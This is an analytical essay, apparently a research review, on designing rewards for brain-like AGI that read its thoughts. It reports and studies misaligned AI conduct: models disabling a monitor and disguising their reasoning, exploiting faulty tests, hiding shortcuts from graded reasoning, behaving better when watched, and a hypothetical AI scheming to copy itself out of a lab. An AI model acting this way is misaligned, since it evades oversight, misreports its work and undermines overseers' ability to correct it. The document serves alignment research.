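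An assessor's accuracy may also depend on its size. Byrnes believes that the brain's assessor for overall valence has orders of magnitude more neurons than its assessor for salivation, and is far more accurate as a result. An assessor that controls an AGI's reward would presumably have to be large too. Small ones might need little enough compute to use in bulk, and he suggests adding 30,000 of them, one for each word in the dictionary. Their outputs would give programmers a rough view of what the AGI was thinking about, without affecting the reward. They might reveal, for instance, that the flourishing assessor responded mainly to thoughts about videos.

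Byrnes revised the series in January 2026, but this design barely changed. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* leaves it out of the highlights, and his change log for that part of the series lists only minor edits. His wording is slightly more cautious, since in the 2024 text he was "pretty optimistic" that programmers could technically create the desire for human flourishing, and now he finds it "pretty plausible".

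A more relevant addition elsewhere in the revision is Byrnes's warning against relying on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. People might never understand some entries in an AGI's world-model, there would be millions to examine, and they would keep changing. A company that kept pausing its AGI to study them might also lose to a less careful competitor. A Thought Assessor is a crude, automatic form of interpretability that avoids part of this problem because it runs all the time and nobody has to inspect each entry. But a frozen assessor is still vulnerable to changes in the world-model.

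The revision also recommends reward function design as a research programme. Byrnes gives it four stars out of five for priority, or five when researchers aim it narrowly at alignment. He says the field is tiny because reinforcement learning researchers have mostly studied how to maximise rewards rather than what the rewards should be.

### Combining several assessors

The reward could also depend on concepts other than human flourishing. Byrnes suggests assessors for whether a plan involves being helpful, and for whether it involves deceiving, manipulating or hurting anyone, or breaking human norms. Others would check whether the AGI plans to tamper with its own learning process, and whether the plan would be low-impact by common-sense standards. Programmers might add an assessor for a particular task, such as designing a better solar panel, although he thinks a reward based on the task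 alone would be catastrophic.

The reward function has to turn all these scores into one number. Byrnes thinks adding them up is probably a bad method, because a plan could do terribly on every safety assessor but one and make up for it with an enormous score on that one. He would rather apply a function with strongly diminishing returns to each score before adding, or set a minimum acceptable level, or both.

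The table below illustrates the difference with three invented plans. The last two columns compare adding the scores directly with adding their square roots, which is one form of diminishing returns.

| Plan | Flourishing | Honesty | Nobody gets hurt | Sum of scores | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 49 | 49 | 49 | 147 | 21 |
| Lopsided | 225 | 0 | 0 | 225 | 15 |
| Extreme | 900 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 30 |

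Adding the scores ranks the balanced plan last. Adding their square roots instead moves it ahead of the lopsided plan, but the extreme plan still wins because square roots have no upper limit, so a large enough score can outweigh anything. A function that levels off would prevent this, as would rejecting any plan with a score below 25. That threshold would exclude both of the dishonest and harmful plans, however high they scored on flourishing.

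A very capable planner is likely to find extreme plans, so the choice of function matters more as the AGI improves. Strict thresholds can also leave the AGI with no acceptable plan, in which case it will do nothing. Byrnes, writing about cautious AGIs more generally, calls this kind of paralysis a failure, but not usually a dangerous one. He worries more that frustrated programmers will then relax the restrictions until the AGI is useful but possibly no longer safe.

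Some of these assessors would also be harder to train than the one for flourishing. The programmers want the AGI to dislike being deceptive itself, but a video of Alice deceiving Bob shows deception by somebody else. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem. An AGI that disliked deception by people would alarm him, because it might take control to stop them. The programmers could let the AGI act and label its own actions, but the actions might be dangerous, and the labels might teach it to avoid getting caught rather than to be honest. By 2026 Byrnes had a vague idea for a solution but little hope that it would work.

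Human flourishing is easier in this respect because it concerns the state of the world, regardless of who brings it about. But Byrnes also wants first-person preferences for safety, because an AGI that minded causing harm much more than it minded harm in general would tend to do nothing when in doubt.

### A possible precedent in the brain

Byrnes argues that the human brain already uses rewards that depend on thoughts, and that compassion relies on them. He contrasts them with what he calls behaviorist rewards, which depend only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. Nearly all the reward functions AI researchers use are behaviorist.

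In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he illustrates the contrast with a thought experiment. An all-powerful being offers him a series of deals that harm intelligent aliens, who live so far away that nothing about them could ever reach him. Nobody will find out what he chooses. By the tenth day, he is offered a bubble tea for his spouse in exchange for destroying a planet of billions of happy aliens. He would refuse, and he attributes this to the reward that the thought produces, since thinking about the suffering aliens would be unpleasant in the same direct way as stubbing his toe.

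An AGI with a behaviorist reward would lack that deterrent. If it profited from breaking a rule and wasn't caught, only the gain would affect its reward. Byrnes concludes that an AGI that learns from rewards will need some that depend on its thoughts. He does not think such rewards are enough, because a curiosity reward also depends on the agent's thoughts, and he expects it to make misalignment worse.

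*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) sets out Byrnes's hypothesis about compassion, which begins with a detector for other people. Crude circuits in the brainstem, fixed from birth, respond to faces, voices, ways of walking and certain kinds of touch. When one responds, it switches on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). A learned predictor learns which thoughts accompany the flag, and later it can switch the flag on by itself when a person merely thinks about somebody.

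The brain would limit this predictor by controlling when it learns. The predictor updates while the senses detect another person. Its learning rate drops to zero when nobody is there, but it still responds to thoughts about people. So someone can think of an absent friend a thousand times, with no face or voice to confirm the thought, without the predictor learning to ignore the friend.

Byrnes gives a more general reason for the brain to control learning in this way. Suppose a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift. If the predictor updated on whatever the person was thinking about, it would link fear to Taylor Swift. In his account, the brainstem first pulls attention to the spider, and the predictor learns only while the person is attending to what they see. It then links fear to spiders, webs and perhaps a corner of the basement.

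Compassion requires more than the flag. Byrnes proposes that the flag briefly turns attention away from a person's own bodily feelings, so that predictors trained on those feelings respond to how the other person seems to feel. A friend's apparent pain then produces a negative reward, but the reward is positive if the brain classes the other person as an enemy. The strength of the reward depends on how important the encounter feels.

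The labelled videos in the AGI design serve the same purpose as the faces and voices. In both cases, the predictor learns only when it has reliable evidence and keeps producing rewards when it has none. But the brain's version has two advantages. Its predictor gets corrections whenever the person meets somebody, while a frozen assessor gets none. Also, an inherited circuit can recognise a face, whereas people have to judge whether a scene in a video shows human flourishing.

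All of this is a hypothesis, though Byrnes is very sure about the inborn detectors and the learned predictors. He feels "pretty good" about the control of learning rates and the reading of other people's feelings, although these ideas are newer. He calls the compassion circuit itself speculative and oversimplified at best. He does not know where the flag is in the brain, but his best guess is a small group of cells in the medial preoptic hypothalamus. Researchers could test the idea by finding the brain's face detector, tracing its outgoing connections and studying each target.

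The evidence from animal experiments is inconclusive. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and freed trapped rats they were friendly with. He says neither result requires his circuit, because rats might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. The preprint version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still presents the theory as a sketch.

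Other researchers support the wider picture of the brain behind the hypothesis, which Byrnes divides into a learning part and a steering part. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises this division as a "remarkable synthesis". Its writer had earlier proposed that evolution gave the brain many specific goals for learning. But many evolutionary psychologists would reject a premise of Byrnes's picture, that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch. He names Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among the likely opponents. If some social concepts are innate, the brain may not need a learned detector to find them.

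Even if Byrnes is right about people, an AGI with a similar circuit might not care about the same things. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he lists a wrong "moral circle" as one of three ways the approach could fail. A detector that responds to the wrong beings would direct the AGI's compassion to them.

### When a prediction confirms itself

Byrnes describes another way the brain may protect a learned reaction, which he calls "defer-to-predictor mode", but it has a clear drawback. When the hardwired circuit that controls a reaction has no evidence of its own, it uses the prediction instead, and the resulting reaction also becomes the predictor's training signal.

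Suppose the thought of a nearby spider leads the predictor to output a fear level of 6. With no evidence either way, the hardwired circuit also produces a fear level of 6, so the error is zero and the predictor learns nothing. Its output changes only if the circuit overrides it, for example by forcing the fear level down to 0, which produces an error of −6.

This is often useful. Someone who feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater gets no warmer during the 30 seconds it takes to fetch it. On Byrnes's account, the person keeps going because the brain treats its prediction of pleasure as correct until the sweater is on.

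He suspects that the brain's value function works more like this than like the TD learning in textbooks. Such a value function would slow the erosion of a hand-set value but not prevent it. A thought that brought no reward would count as a lack of evidence instead of a reward of 0, so a value of 10 would hold as long as the AGI kept thinking about human flourishing. When it moved on to a thought worth 0, that 0 would become the training signal for the earlier thought, whose value would drop from 10 to 9 at a learning rate of 0.1. The person detector would avoid this loss because its learning rate is zero whenever nobody is present.

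The drawback is that a wrong prediction can confirm itself as well as a right one. The writer Scott Alexander calls the result a "trapped prior", a belief so strong that experience no longer corrects it. Garden spiders are harmless, but if the idea of a spider causes intense fear, the brain may never receive a signal that contradicts the fear. Byrnes says that thousands of encounters might leave the fear unchanged. In a reply to a reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he adds that the predicted reaction is generally weaker than the reaction to a real spider, but still real and unpleasant.

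Carefully designed exposure therapy can sometimes release a trapped prior. Byrnes uses a story from the therapist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy and wanted to join the stage crew for a play. His drama teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder, terrified, until the fear suddenly vanished after about 15 minutes. Byrnes guesses that the brainstem eventually overrode the prediction because nothing was happening, and that this one correction retrained the predictor. He admits this is speculation on top of speculation.

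A frozen assessor would have the same weakness in a stronger form, because nothing can override it while the freeze lasts. Suppose it learned to respond to people talking about human flourishing instead of to flourishing itself. The AGI would get a reward for thinking about such talk, and its value function would learn that the talk was good. The freeze would protect this mistaken value from erosion, as it would a good one. Further sessions with labelled videos could serve as the AGI's exposure therapy, but the programmers would first have to notice the mistake and choose videos that revealed it.

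### Pointing to a concept instead of defining it

The best argument for a concept-reading reward is that nobody has to define human flourishing in code. The AGI has already learned the concept from the world and from human language, so the programmers only have to point the reward to it.

The reader who raised the sugar example preferred a reward function based on mathematical definitions of agency and consciousness, if researchers could find them, because it would not depend on the AGI's world-model at all. Byrnes replied that this sounded lovely but he had no idea how to write the code. Even ordinary concepts such as honesty and daytime are hard to define in terms of physical objects and their positions, and human flourishing is much harder.

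People manage without such definitions. Byrnes gives the example of a person in debt who imagines being out of debt, finds the thought appealing and starts making plans. The person learned this concept, and it acquired a value that now guides complicated behaviour over months or years. Byrnes expects the motivations of a brain-like AGI to work similarly by default.

Pointing to a concept also takes much less information than defining it. Suppose an AGI has a million concepts and the programmers want to pick out one. If each label ruled out half of the remaining candidates, 20 labels would be enough, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. A definition of human flourishing would have to cover health, freedom, friendship and much else, and how they trade off against one another. With labels, the programmers can leave all of that to the AGI's own concept.

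Real labels would be far less efficient, especially for concepts that usually appear together. Most videos of flourishing people also show happy people, so thousands of labels might still not separate "flourishing" from "happiness". The programmers would need unusual examples, such as someone content in a drugged stupor, or a scientist who is miserable during a difficult year of work that she would not give up. But they can recognise and label such cases without being able to write down the rule they are using.

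## The case that the specification problem returns in the reward

Labels can spare the programmers from defining human flourishing, but the reward function is still code that turns a measurement into a number. If that number is high in a situation the programmers would dislike, the AGI will learn to value that situation. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means scoring well on the reward as written without doing what its designers intended. For example, a program playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners collected points by spinning its burning boat in circles instead of following the course.

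Setting a value by hand was attractive partly because it bypassed the reward function. Designing a reward to support that value means again having to specify in code what deserves a reward. Byrnes supplies most of the arguments for this objection, although he also hopes to find a reward function that avoids this problem.

### Lying and getting caught lying

Suppose the programmers give lying a value of −10 by hand and try to support it with a behaviorist reward, which ignores the AGI's thoughts. They want to penalise the AGI by 10 whenever it lies, but their code can apply the penalty only when something detects the lie. The code for penalising lying is therefore the same as the code for penalising getting caught lying. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that the AGI will end up wanting to avoid getting caught.

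Suppose that each lie gains the AGI 2, that supervisors catch nine lies in ten, and that the penalty for a caught lie is 10. As long as the AGI can't predict which lies they will catch, a lie is worth 2 − 0.9 × 10 = −7 on average, and the AGI does better by being honest. But a capable AGI will form separate concepts for lies that people notice and lies that they don't. A noticed lie brings a reward of −8, and an unnoticed one brings 2. If both concepts start with a value of −10 and the learning rate is 0.1, the value of an unnoticed lie rises above zero after 18 of them. Better supervision would make unnoticed lies rarer, but each one would still bring a positive reward.

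The reward therefore matches the concept of honesty in the cases that supervisors notice and contradicts it in the cases they miss. The missed cases matter most, because people need an AGI's honesty mainly when they cannot check what it tells them.

Byrnes expects the resulting AI to scheme, pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to do great harm. His standard example is an AI in a lab that wants to get a copy of itself onto the internet, where the copy could gather money and power. This "friend on the outside" would help the AI earn almost any reward. It could buy computing power for an AI that wants to win video games, or hire ghostwriters for one that wants to produce a great scientific paper. Byrnes admits that the argument is not conclusive, because reinforcement learning often fails to find the strategy with the highest reward.

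Programmers could set honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, and punish the AGI whenever it takes one. Byrnes recommends honeypots as a check but doubts that they would change what the AGI wants. He compares the AGI to a prisoner whom guards have caught and harshly punished after several escape attempts. The punishments taught the prisoner which attempts fail, but he still wants to be free. If a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, he will leave rather than wait for the police.

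Another hope is that the AGI will learn "follow the rules" because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Byrnes replies that learning algorithms can already learn such exceptions. A game-playing program can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. Simplicity might decide which rule the AGI learns if it had no evidence either way, but an AGI that has got away with breaking rules has evidence for the exception.

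The programmers could also improve the supervision. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, has said he is most optimistic about reward functions that get smarter in parallel with the AI they train. Byrnes grants that AI assistants might stop an AGI from drifting very far towards scheming, but argues that they would miss something, so the AGI would still learn the difference between breaking a rule and getting caught. This reply is weaker than the rest of his case because it shows that some reward for unnoticed lies would remain, but not that this reward would outweigh everything else the AGI had learned.

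### Which thoughts should count

A concept-reading reward seems to avoid the problem, because an AGI that deceives someone will usually be thinking about deception, whether or not anybody notices the deceit. If a Thought Assessor detects that thought, the penalty follows immediately.

A reader of Byrnes's essay doubted that this was enough, because the programmers would be rewarding an internal sign of sincerity, which the AGI might learn to produce without being sincere. The reward would then still teach the AGI to "follow the rules unless you can get away with it", though getting away with it would mean getting past a detector in its own mind. Byrnes partly agreed, and noted that his pessimistic argument already covers some rewards that depend on thoughts, such as curiosity. He says in the essay that its main weakness is that it doesn't explain in detail when the argument fails for such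 rewards.

He makes a related point in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He thinks that putting a second learning algorithm inside the reward function would change the form of specification gaming without removing it. He says that if somebody specified the algorithm's training data and the error it was meant to reduce, he could explain how an AI would game the result. This challenge applies to his own design for rewarding thoughts of human flourishing, because its Thought Assessor is a learning algorithm inside the reward function, trained on labelled videos.

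The simplest way to game a detector is to find something that triggers it with little effort. In the invented example below, a frozen assessor responds to thoughts of human flourishing, and the AGI receives a small penalty for effort.

| What the AGI does | Assessor's reward | Cost of effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out a plan that helps people | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Imagines a town of flourishing people | 8 | 1 | 7 |
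| Remembers one of the labelled videos | 9 | 0 | 9 |

TD learning will raise the value of remembering videos above the value of helping people because remembering videos brings more reward, whether or not the AGI intends any deception.

An assessor for "this plan will lead to human flourishing" would be harder to trigger with daydreams and memories, because they do not lead to anything. The AGI could still gain reward by being too optimistic about its plans. Its world-model limits this optimism because it learns from failed predictions regardless of reward. But the correction may come too late if a plan takes decades or nobody measures its results.

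Errors also matter more as the AGI considers more options. Suppose that the assessor's score for each plan is the plan's true merit plus a random error, and that both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 1,000 scores will average about 4.6, and half of that will be error. If the errors are three times as large, the highest score will average about 10.2, and nine-tenths of that will be error.

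In both cases the chosen plan is still better than average, by about 2.3 in the first and 1.0 in the second. So an imperfect assessor can be useful even when the AGI selects plans by the assessor's scores. The danger is greater if the assessor occasionally makes errors much larger than any real difference between plans, because a wide search will tend to find those errors. Byrnes expects such errors, since trained classifiers are known to give strange outputs on unfamiliar inputs. Programmers could penalise unfamiliar plans, but he points out that this would also discourage the original ideas that make an AGI useful.

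### Why have a reward at all?

Suppose the programmers solved all these problems and wrote code that captured exactly what they wanted. Byrnes asked a reader who had recommended some mathematically defined goals why an AGI would then need a reward function. The programmers could delete the reinforcement learning and put the motivation straight into the planner. The AGI's values could not erode because it would no longer be learning them. On this argument, changing the reward is unnecessary if the code is perfect and unsafe if it isn't, because the AGI will learn its values from a reward that contains mistakes.

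The first half of this dilemma overlooks that a program with an exactly defined goal still has to learn how to reach it. The rules of Go define a win exactly, but they do not specify which move to make when the end of the game is 200 moves away. The program has to learn which positions usually lead to a win, and it learns this from a reward for winning. Similarly, an AGI with a perfect test for human flourishing would still have to learn how much a charged battery is worth today.

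The second half assumes that an imperfect reward produces bad values, but whether it does depends on the kind of imperfection. In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), a talk about natural agents, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that reward signals are evidence of what is valuable, not what the mind tries to maximise. He compares them to the light on the retina, which helps a person judge how far away an object is. He says TD learning can still arrive at the right values from an imperfect signal if the signal is correct on average.

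He adds that learning fails if the signal is systematically misleading, as when the aim is healthy eating and the signal is sugar. A detector that always responds more strongly to memories of videos than to helping people would mislead in this way. Programmers can therefore use an imperfect reward only if its errors cancel out, which they will not do if an AGI can find and repeat them.

### The snake pit

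If nobody can write the right reward in advance, perhaps a program can find it. In their chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, suggest a similar approach, in which a neural network builds a reward from measurable signals to suit each user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user could then report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward.

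On a podcast, Silver applied this idea to the story of an AI that covers the world in paperclips because somebody asked it to make as many as possible. He said that if the AI's overall goal were to support human well-being, it would notice when the paperclips began to distress people and change what it was optimising.

Byrnes replies that an AI could exploit every one of these signals. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or drug the user to increase their hours of sleep. If the reward depends on the user's feedback, the AI could force the user to give good feedback.

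He then imagines that the network can adjust 100 settings, one for each signal. If every combination of settings leads to dangerous behaviour, being able to choose between them doesn't help. He calls the space of possible rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit". He repeated this argument to a reader who suggested simulating groups of AI agents and searching for reward functions that made them cooperate.

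The argument works only if every available setting is bad, but Byrnes thinks a good reward function probably exists, because the human one produces compassion at least some of the time. He also agrees that programmers would have to tune such a function by experiment, since nobody could calculate the right strengths for its drives in advance. People differ in how strong their innate drives are, and he thinks those at the extremes of almost any drive tend to have serious psychological problems.

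The snake-pit argument is therefore a reason to look for a better family of rewards before tuning one. Concept-reading rewards include the AGI's own thoughts among their inputs, which makes them a different family from Silver and Sutton's. The programmers could adjust which concepts the assessors detect, how much reward each one brings and how the reward function combines them. Pointing to a concept is easier than defining it, so this family may contain good settings that programmers could never have written by hand, though nobody has shown that it does.

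### Testing and revising the reward

Programmers would not have to get the reward right on the first attempt. They could show a frozen assessor new videos and look for mistakes before connecting it to the reward function. They could then train the AGI, watch what it did, switch it off and change the reward. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and credits it with much of the success of reinforcement learning so far. For example, the programmers of the spinning boat could add waypoints along the course and try again.

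Byrnes expects the loop to fail once an AGI can anticipate it. An AGI that expects its programmers to interfere will plan around them, just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed will pack a lunch. It might hide the problem until they could no longer switch it off. There may be warning signs before then, such as clumsy attempts at deception, but Byrnes fears that developers would train away the visible behaviour and believe they had fixed the problem.

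Test results would also have to hold in situations unlike the tests. Byrnes suggests that an AGI might learn compassion for other AIs in a simulation and then be indifferent to people in the real world.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson (2025) proposes a way to make an agent corrigible without trying to find the right goal for it. An agent is corrigible if its goal gives it no reason to avoid changes that people make through approved channels. Hudson's method takes a goal that may be wrong and changes the reward so that the agent accepts corrections while pursuing that goal.

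Hudson illustrates the problem using an agent that has to reach a target on a grid. The direct route crosses a tile that sometimes triggers a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere disables those requests. An agent whose only goal is to reach the target will go straight there and refuse to shut down. If the programmers forbid refusals, the agent will detour to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it will go back over the tile to trigger more requests.

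The transformation starts by letting the agent refuse any update at no cost, which removes the reason to press the button. The programmers then calculate how good each action would be under the original goal if the agent refused all updates. The agent receives that amount as its reward even when it accepts them, plus a small bonus δ (delta) for accepting:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts updates

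Here Q is the action's value under the original goal. The table shows the effect with invented values and a bonus of 1. Going directly and accepting has a Q of only 5 because the agent may have to shut down before it reaches the target.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly and accept updates | 5 | 11 |
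| Press the button first and refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first and accept | 8 | 9 |

The agent now does best by going straight to the target and accepting a request if one comes. It also has to be myopic, with a discount factor of 0, so that it maximizes only its next reward. It can still act with foresight because Q already includes the long-term results, but it gains nothing by protecting its goal for later.

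Hudson proves that this works for any goal that does not include its own survival as an end in itself. The agent performs as well as before until the first request for an update. When no updates take effect, no other corrigible goal would do better by the original goal's standard. The proof assumes that an action has the same consequences whatever goal the agent has. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it cannot raise the reward by tampering.

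The transformation has a side effect that helps keep values in place. When the discount factor is 0, the TD target is the reward, so an action whose learned value equals its reward has a TD error of zero. Hudson does not discuss hand-set values, but the programmers could in principle use this reward to hold chosen action values steady. They would still need a value for every action, and those values come from the original goal. If that goal favours memories of videos, the AGI will pursue such memories while accepting correction.

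Hudson's experiment with language models shows this division. Three models received coding tasks that they could complete only by exploiting faulty tests. Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if they planned to cheat. When the models had an option to disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time with the ordinary goal of passing the tests, but 1 per cent of the time when the prompt gave them the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to almost zero. But they still exploited the tests about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent under the ordinary goal.

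The models had become far more willing to let somebody stop them, but the goal was just as flawed as before. Hudson changed only the instructions in this experiment, so it does not show what would happen if developers trained a model on the transformed reward. Separate grid experiments did use training. In the shutdown experiment, agents with the transformed reward usually behaved as intended, while agents with other rewards almost never did.

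A reader who recommended the method to Byrnes also pointed out a limitation. It relies on an agent that maximises its reward, so it does not suit plans in which the AGI is supposed to care about something else, such as the original plan for a hand-set value. Byrnes replied that mathematical proposals of this type usually skip the problem of finding which concept in a learned, unlabelled world-model corresponds to a human or a shutdown switch. He added that he should perhaps read Hudson's work more carefully. Hudson says that an agent could do a lot of damage before anyone asked it to stop, or could prevent its own shutdown by accident.

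### Do language models aim for the grader's approval?

Nobody can test these arguments on a brain-like AGI, but researchers have tested parts of them on language models. During pretraining, these models learn to predict human text. Developers then improve them with reinforcement learning, using scores from a grader, which is usually an automated program.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model was doing what its developers wanted or what it thought the grader would reward. The two usually coincide, so the researchers had to make them differ. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer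 honesty, and in the other's, the reverse is true.

In one test, the model had explicitly promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
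| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version followed the grader much more closely, in whichever direction the documents pointed. Anyone who saw only the second column would have taken its honesty there for a success. Højmark and colleagues also found an upward trend across 14 tests of coding style, such as which kind of quotation marks to use, although its strength varied by test.

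Both sets of documents made the earlier version break fewer promises than it had before, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much discussion of honesty made it more honest overall. This makes the individual percentages hard to interpret, but the comparison between the two copies is more reliable because both sets discuss honesty.

A similar pattern appeared in gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. The ordinary model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while versions that had learned to exploit flaws in their tests shifted by 86 points. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more common.

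A smaller experiment bears more directly on the difference between cheating and getting caught. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent when the prompt included an extra line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 may have behaved better because it expected somebody to check, or because it read the line as a hint about what the user wanted.

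These results support the claim that reinforcement learning can produce good behaviour that depends on what the model expects the grader to reward, but they don't show that a brain-like AGI would scheme. Byrnes argues that language models get most of their abilities and much of their good behaviour from imitating people, whereas a brain-like AGI would get its motivations from its reward function. He expects this difference to make the AGI more dangerous. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he predicts that specification failures will "come roaring back" with such systems, because their reward functions are written in code instead of natural language.

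### Can a model's inner features serve as a reward?

Other experiments are closer to a concept-reading reward, because they score a model's reasoning or use its internal activity. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes one from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning, and looked for signs that the model was taking shortcuts to score well.

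During the run, language about shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its answers became 26 per cent more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If those signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts it took, then for every 100 at the start there were about 126 at the end. It left about 11 of the 100 unmentioned, and about 46 of the 126, so the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to about 80.

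Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model continued to mention shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the training pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run.

A penalty on an AGI's thoughts of deception might have a similar effect if the AGI could deceive people without activating the concept that the assessor had learned to detect. The analogy is limited because written reasoning is output, and a model can leave things out of it while still using them to reach an answer. An AGI might find it harder to plan a deception without activating its own concept of deception. Whether it could would depend on how many ways its world-model could represent the same plan.

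Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, had more success with a reward based on internal activity. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), they wanted Google's Gemma 3 model to make fewer false claims. A larger model with web search first checked claims in Gemma's answers. The researchers then trained probes, small detectors that work much like Thought Assessors, to predict those judgements from patterns of activity inside Gemma (the "features" of the title).

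When the probes flagged a claim as probably false, Gemma could keep it, withdraw it or correct it. Other probes scored the withdrawals and corrections, and those scores became part of the reward. The rest of the reward came from ratings of whether the response was readable and on topic, which made it harder for Gemma to earn reward with meaningless text.

After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims without help. Another 35 came from placing corrections in the text as the model wrote, which made it more careful afterwards, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The model still made about 63 claims per answer, so it had not simply become less informative, and its results on standard tests were similar to before.

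The probes also made the reward cheaper. Prasad and colleagues estimate that 300 steps of training would have cost about $344,000 with the larger model as the grader, compared with about $3,800 for the probes. This supports the idea that pointing to something a model already represents can be much cheaper than judging every case from outside.

Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the features had kept their meaning. During training, they ran the probes on the activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. Afterwards, they ran the probes on the trained model's own activity and used them to choose the best of 32 attempted corrections. The success rates were almost the same as with the frozen copy, so the probes' ranking of corrections seems to have survived training. The test covered a single training run and measured only how well the probes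 ranked corrections, so the features may have changed in other ways.

The frozen copy makes the experiment less like a concept-reading reward than it first appears. The reward depended on text the trained model produced, so in Byrnes's terms it was a behaviorist reward, although its designers used internal features to calculate it. A reward for thoughts of human flourishing would have to read the AGI's own activity, including thoughts it never expressed. Research on AI monitoring suggests that models trained against a detector can learn to evade it. Prasad and colleagues found that their model learned the intended behaviour instead, but they say this might change with further training.

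A brain-like AGI would train for far more than 360 steps and keep learning for as long as it was in use. Its programmers could copy Goodfire's safeguard by keeping a frozen world-model for the assessor to read, but the frozen model would go out of date, as a frozen copy of the value function would. If the assessor read the current world-model instead, the AGI's learning could gradually change what the assessor responded to.

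## The case for leaving the reward alone

If every reward programmers can write contains mistakes, they may do better to keep the old reward and stop it from changing the hand-set value. Some researchers also argue that a value can last without its own reward, either because values spread from rewarded situations to similar ones or because people learn much of their morality from culture.

### Over-sculpting and under-sculpting

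In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes TD updates as sculpting an AGI's desires into an ever closer match with its reward function, including the function's mistakes. More updating therefore brings more specification gaming. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting and doubts that programmers can easily prevent it.

The obvious response is to update desires less. The AGI can't stop learning facts, but it might manage with few changes to what it wants. The danger then is under-sculpting, in which the AGI keeps whatever desires it had when the updates stopped. Those desires could depend on what it learned first, its training environment, or even the random numbers used to initialize its network.

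Byrnes considers this dependence on history a minor problem, though it makes the AGI harder to predict. Researchers can at least read an over-sculpted AGI's reward function and ask which strategies would score well. He worries more that the desires people want in an AGI rest on fuzzy concepts such as "human flourishing", whose meaning may shift as the AGI learns.

A reader pointed out that the two terms suggest a happy medium, but an AGI could have both problems at once. Its value for flourishing might be attached to an outdated version of the concept while its desire for praise changed to fit every loophole in the reward.

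### Why a fixed stopping time is too crude

Statisticians often stop training a model early because it tends to learn the simple, real pattern in its data before the accidental details. If an AGI similarly learned what its programmers intended before it learned the loopholes, the programmers could stop all updates to its desires in between.

Byrnes doubts that the AGI would learn the intended desire first. For example, "don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" both require the AGI to keep track of what somebody else believes, so neither is obviously simpler. He is fairly sure that the AGI would learn the unintended one first, because people get annoyed when they notice they've been misled, and their annoyance is easy to connect with a penalty. The AGI would then be learning the wrong lesson from the first update onward, and no choice of when to stop would help.

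A hand-set value partly avoids this difficulty, because the programmers choose the concept instead of waiting for the AGI to learn it from rewards. They could stop all updates right after the edit. But the AGI would keep any bad habits it already had, and it could not form good new ones.

### Locking one value and limiting the rest

In Byrnes's more selective version, the updates continue, but the programmers change the learning algorithm so that the value of human flourishing can never fade and no other value can come close to it.

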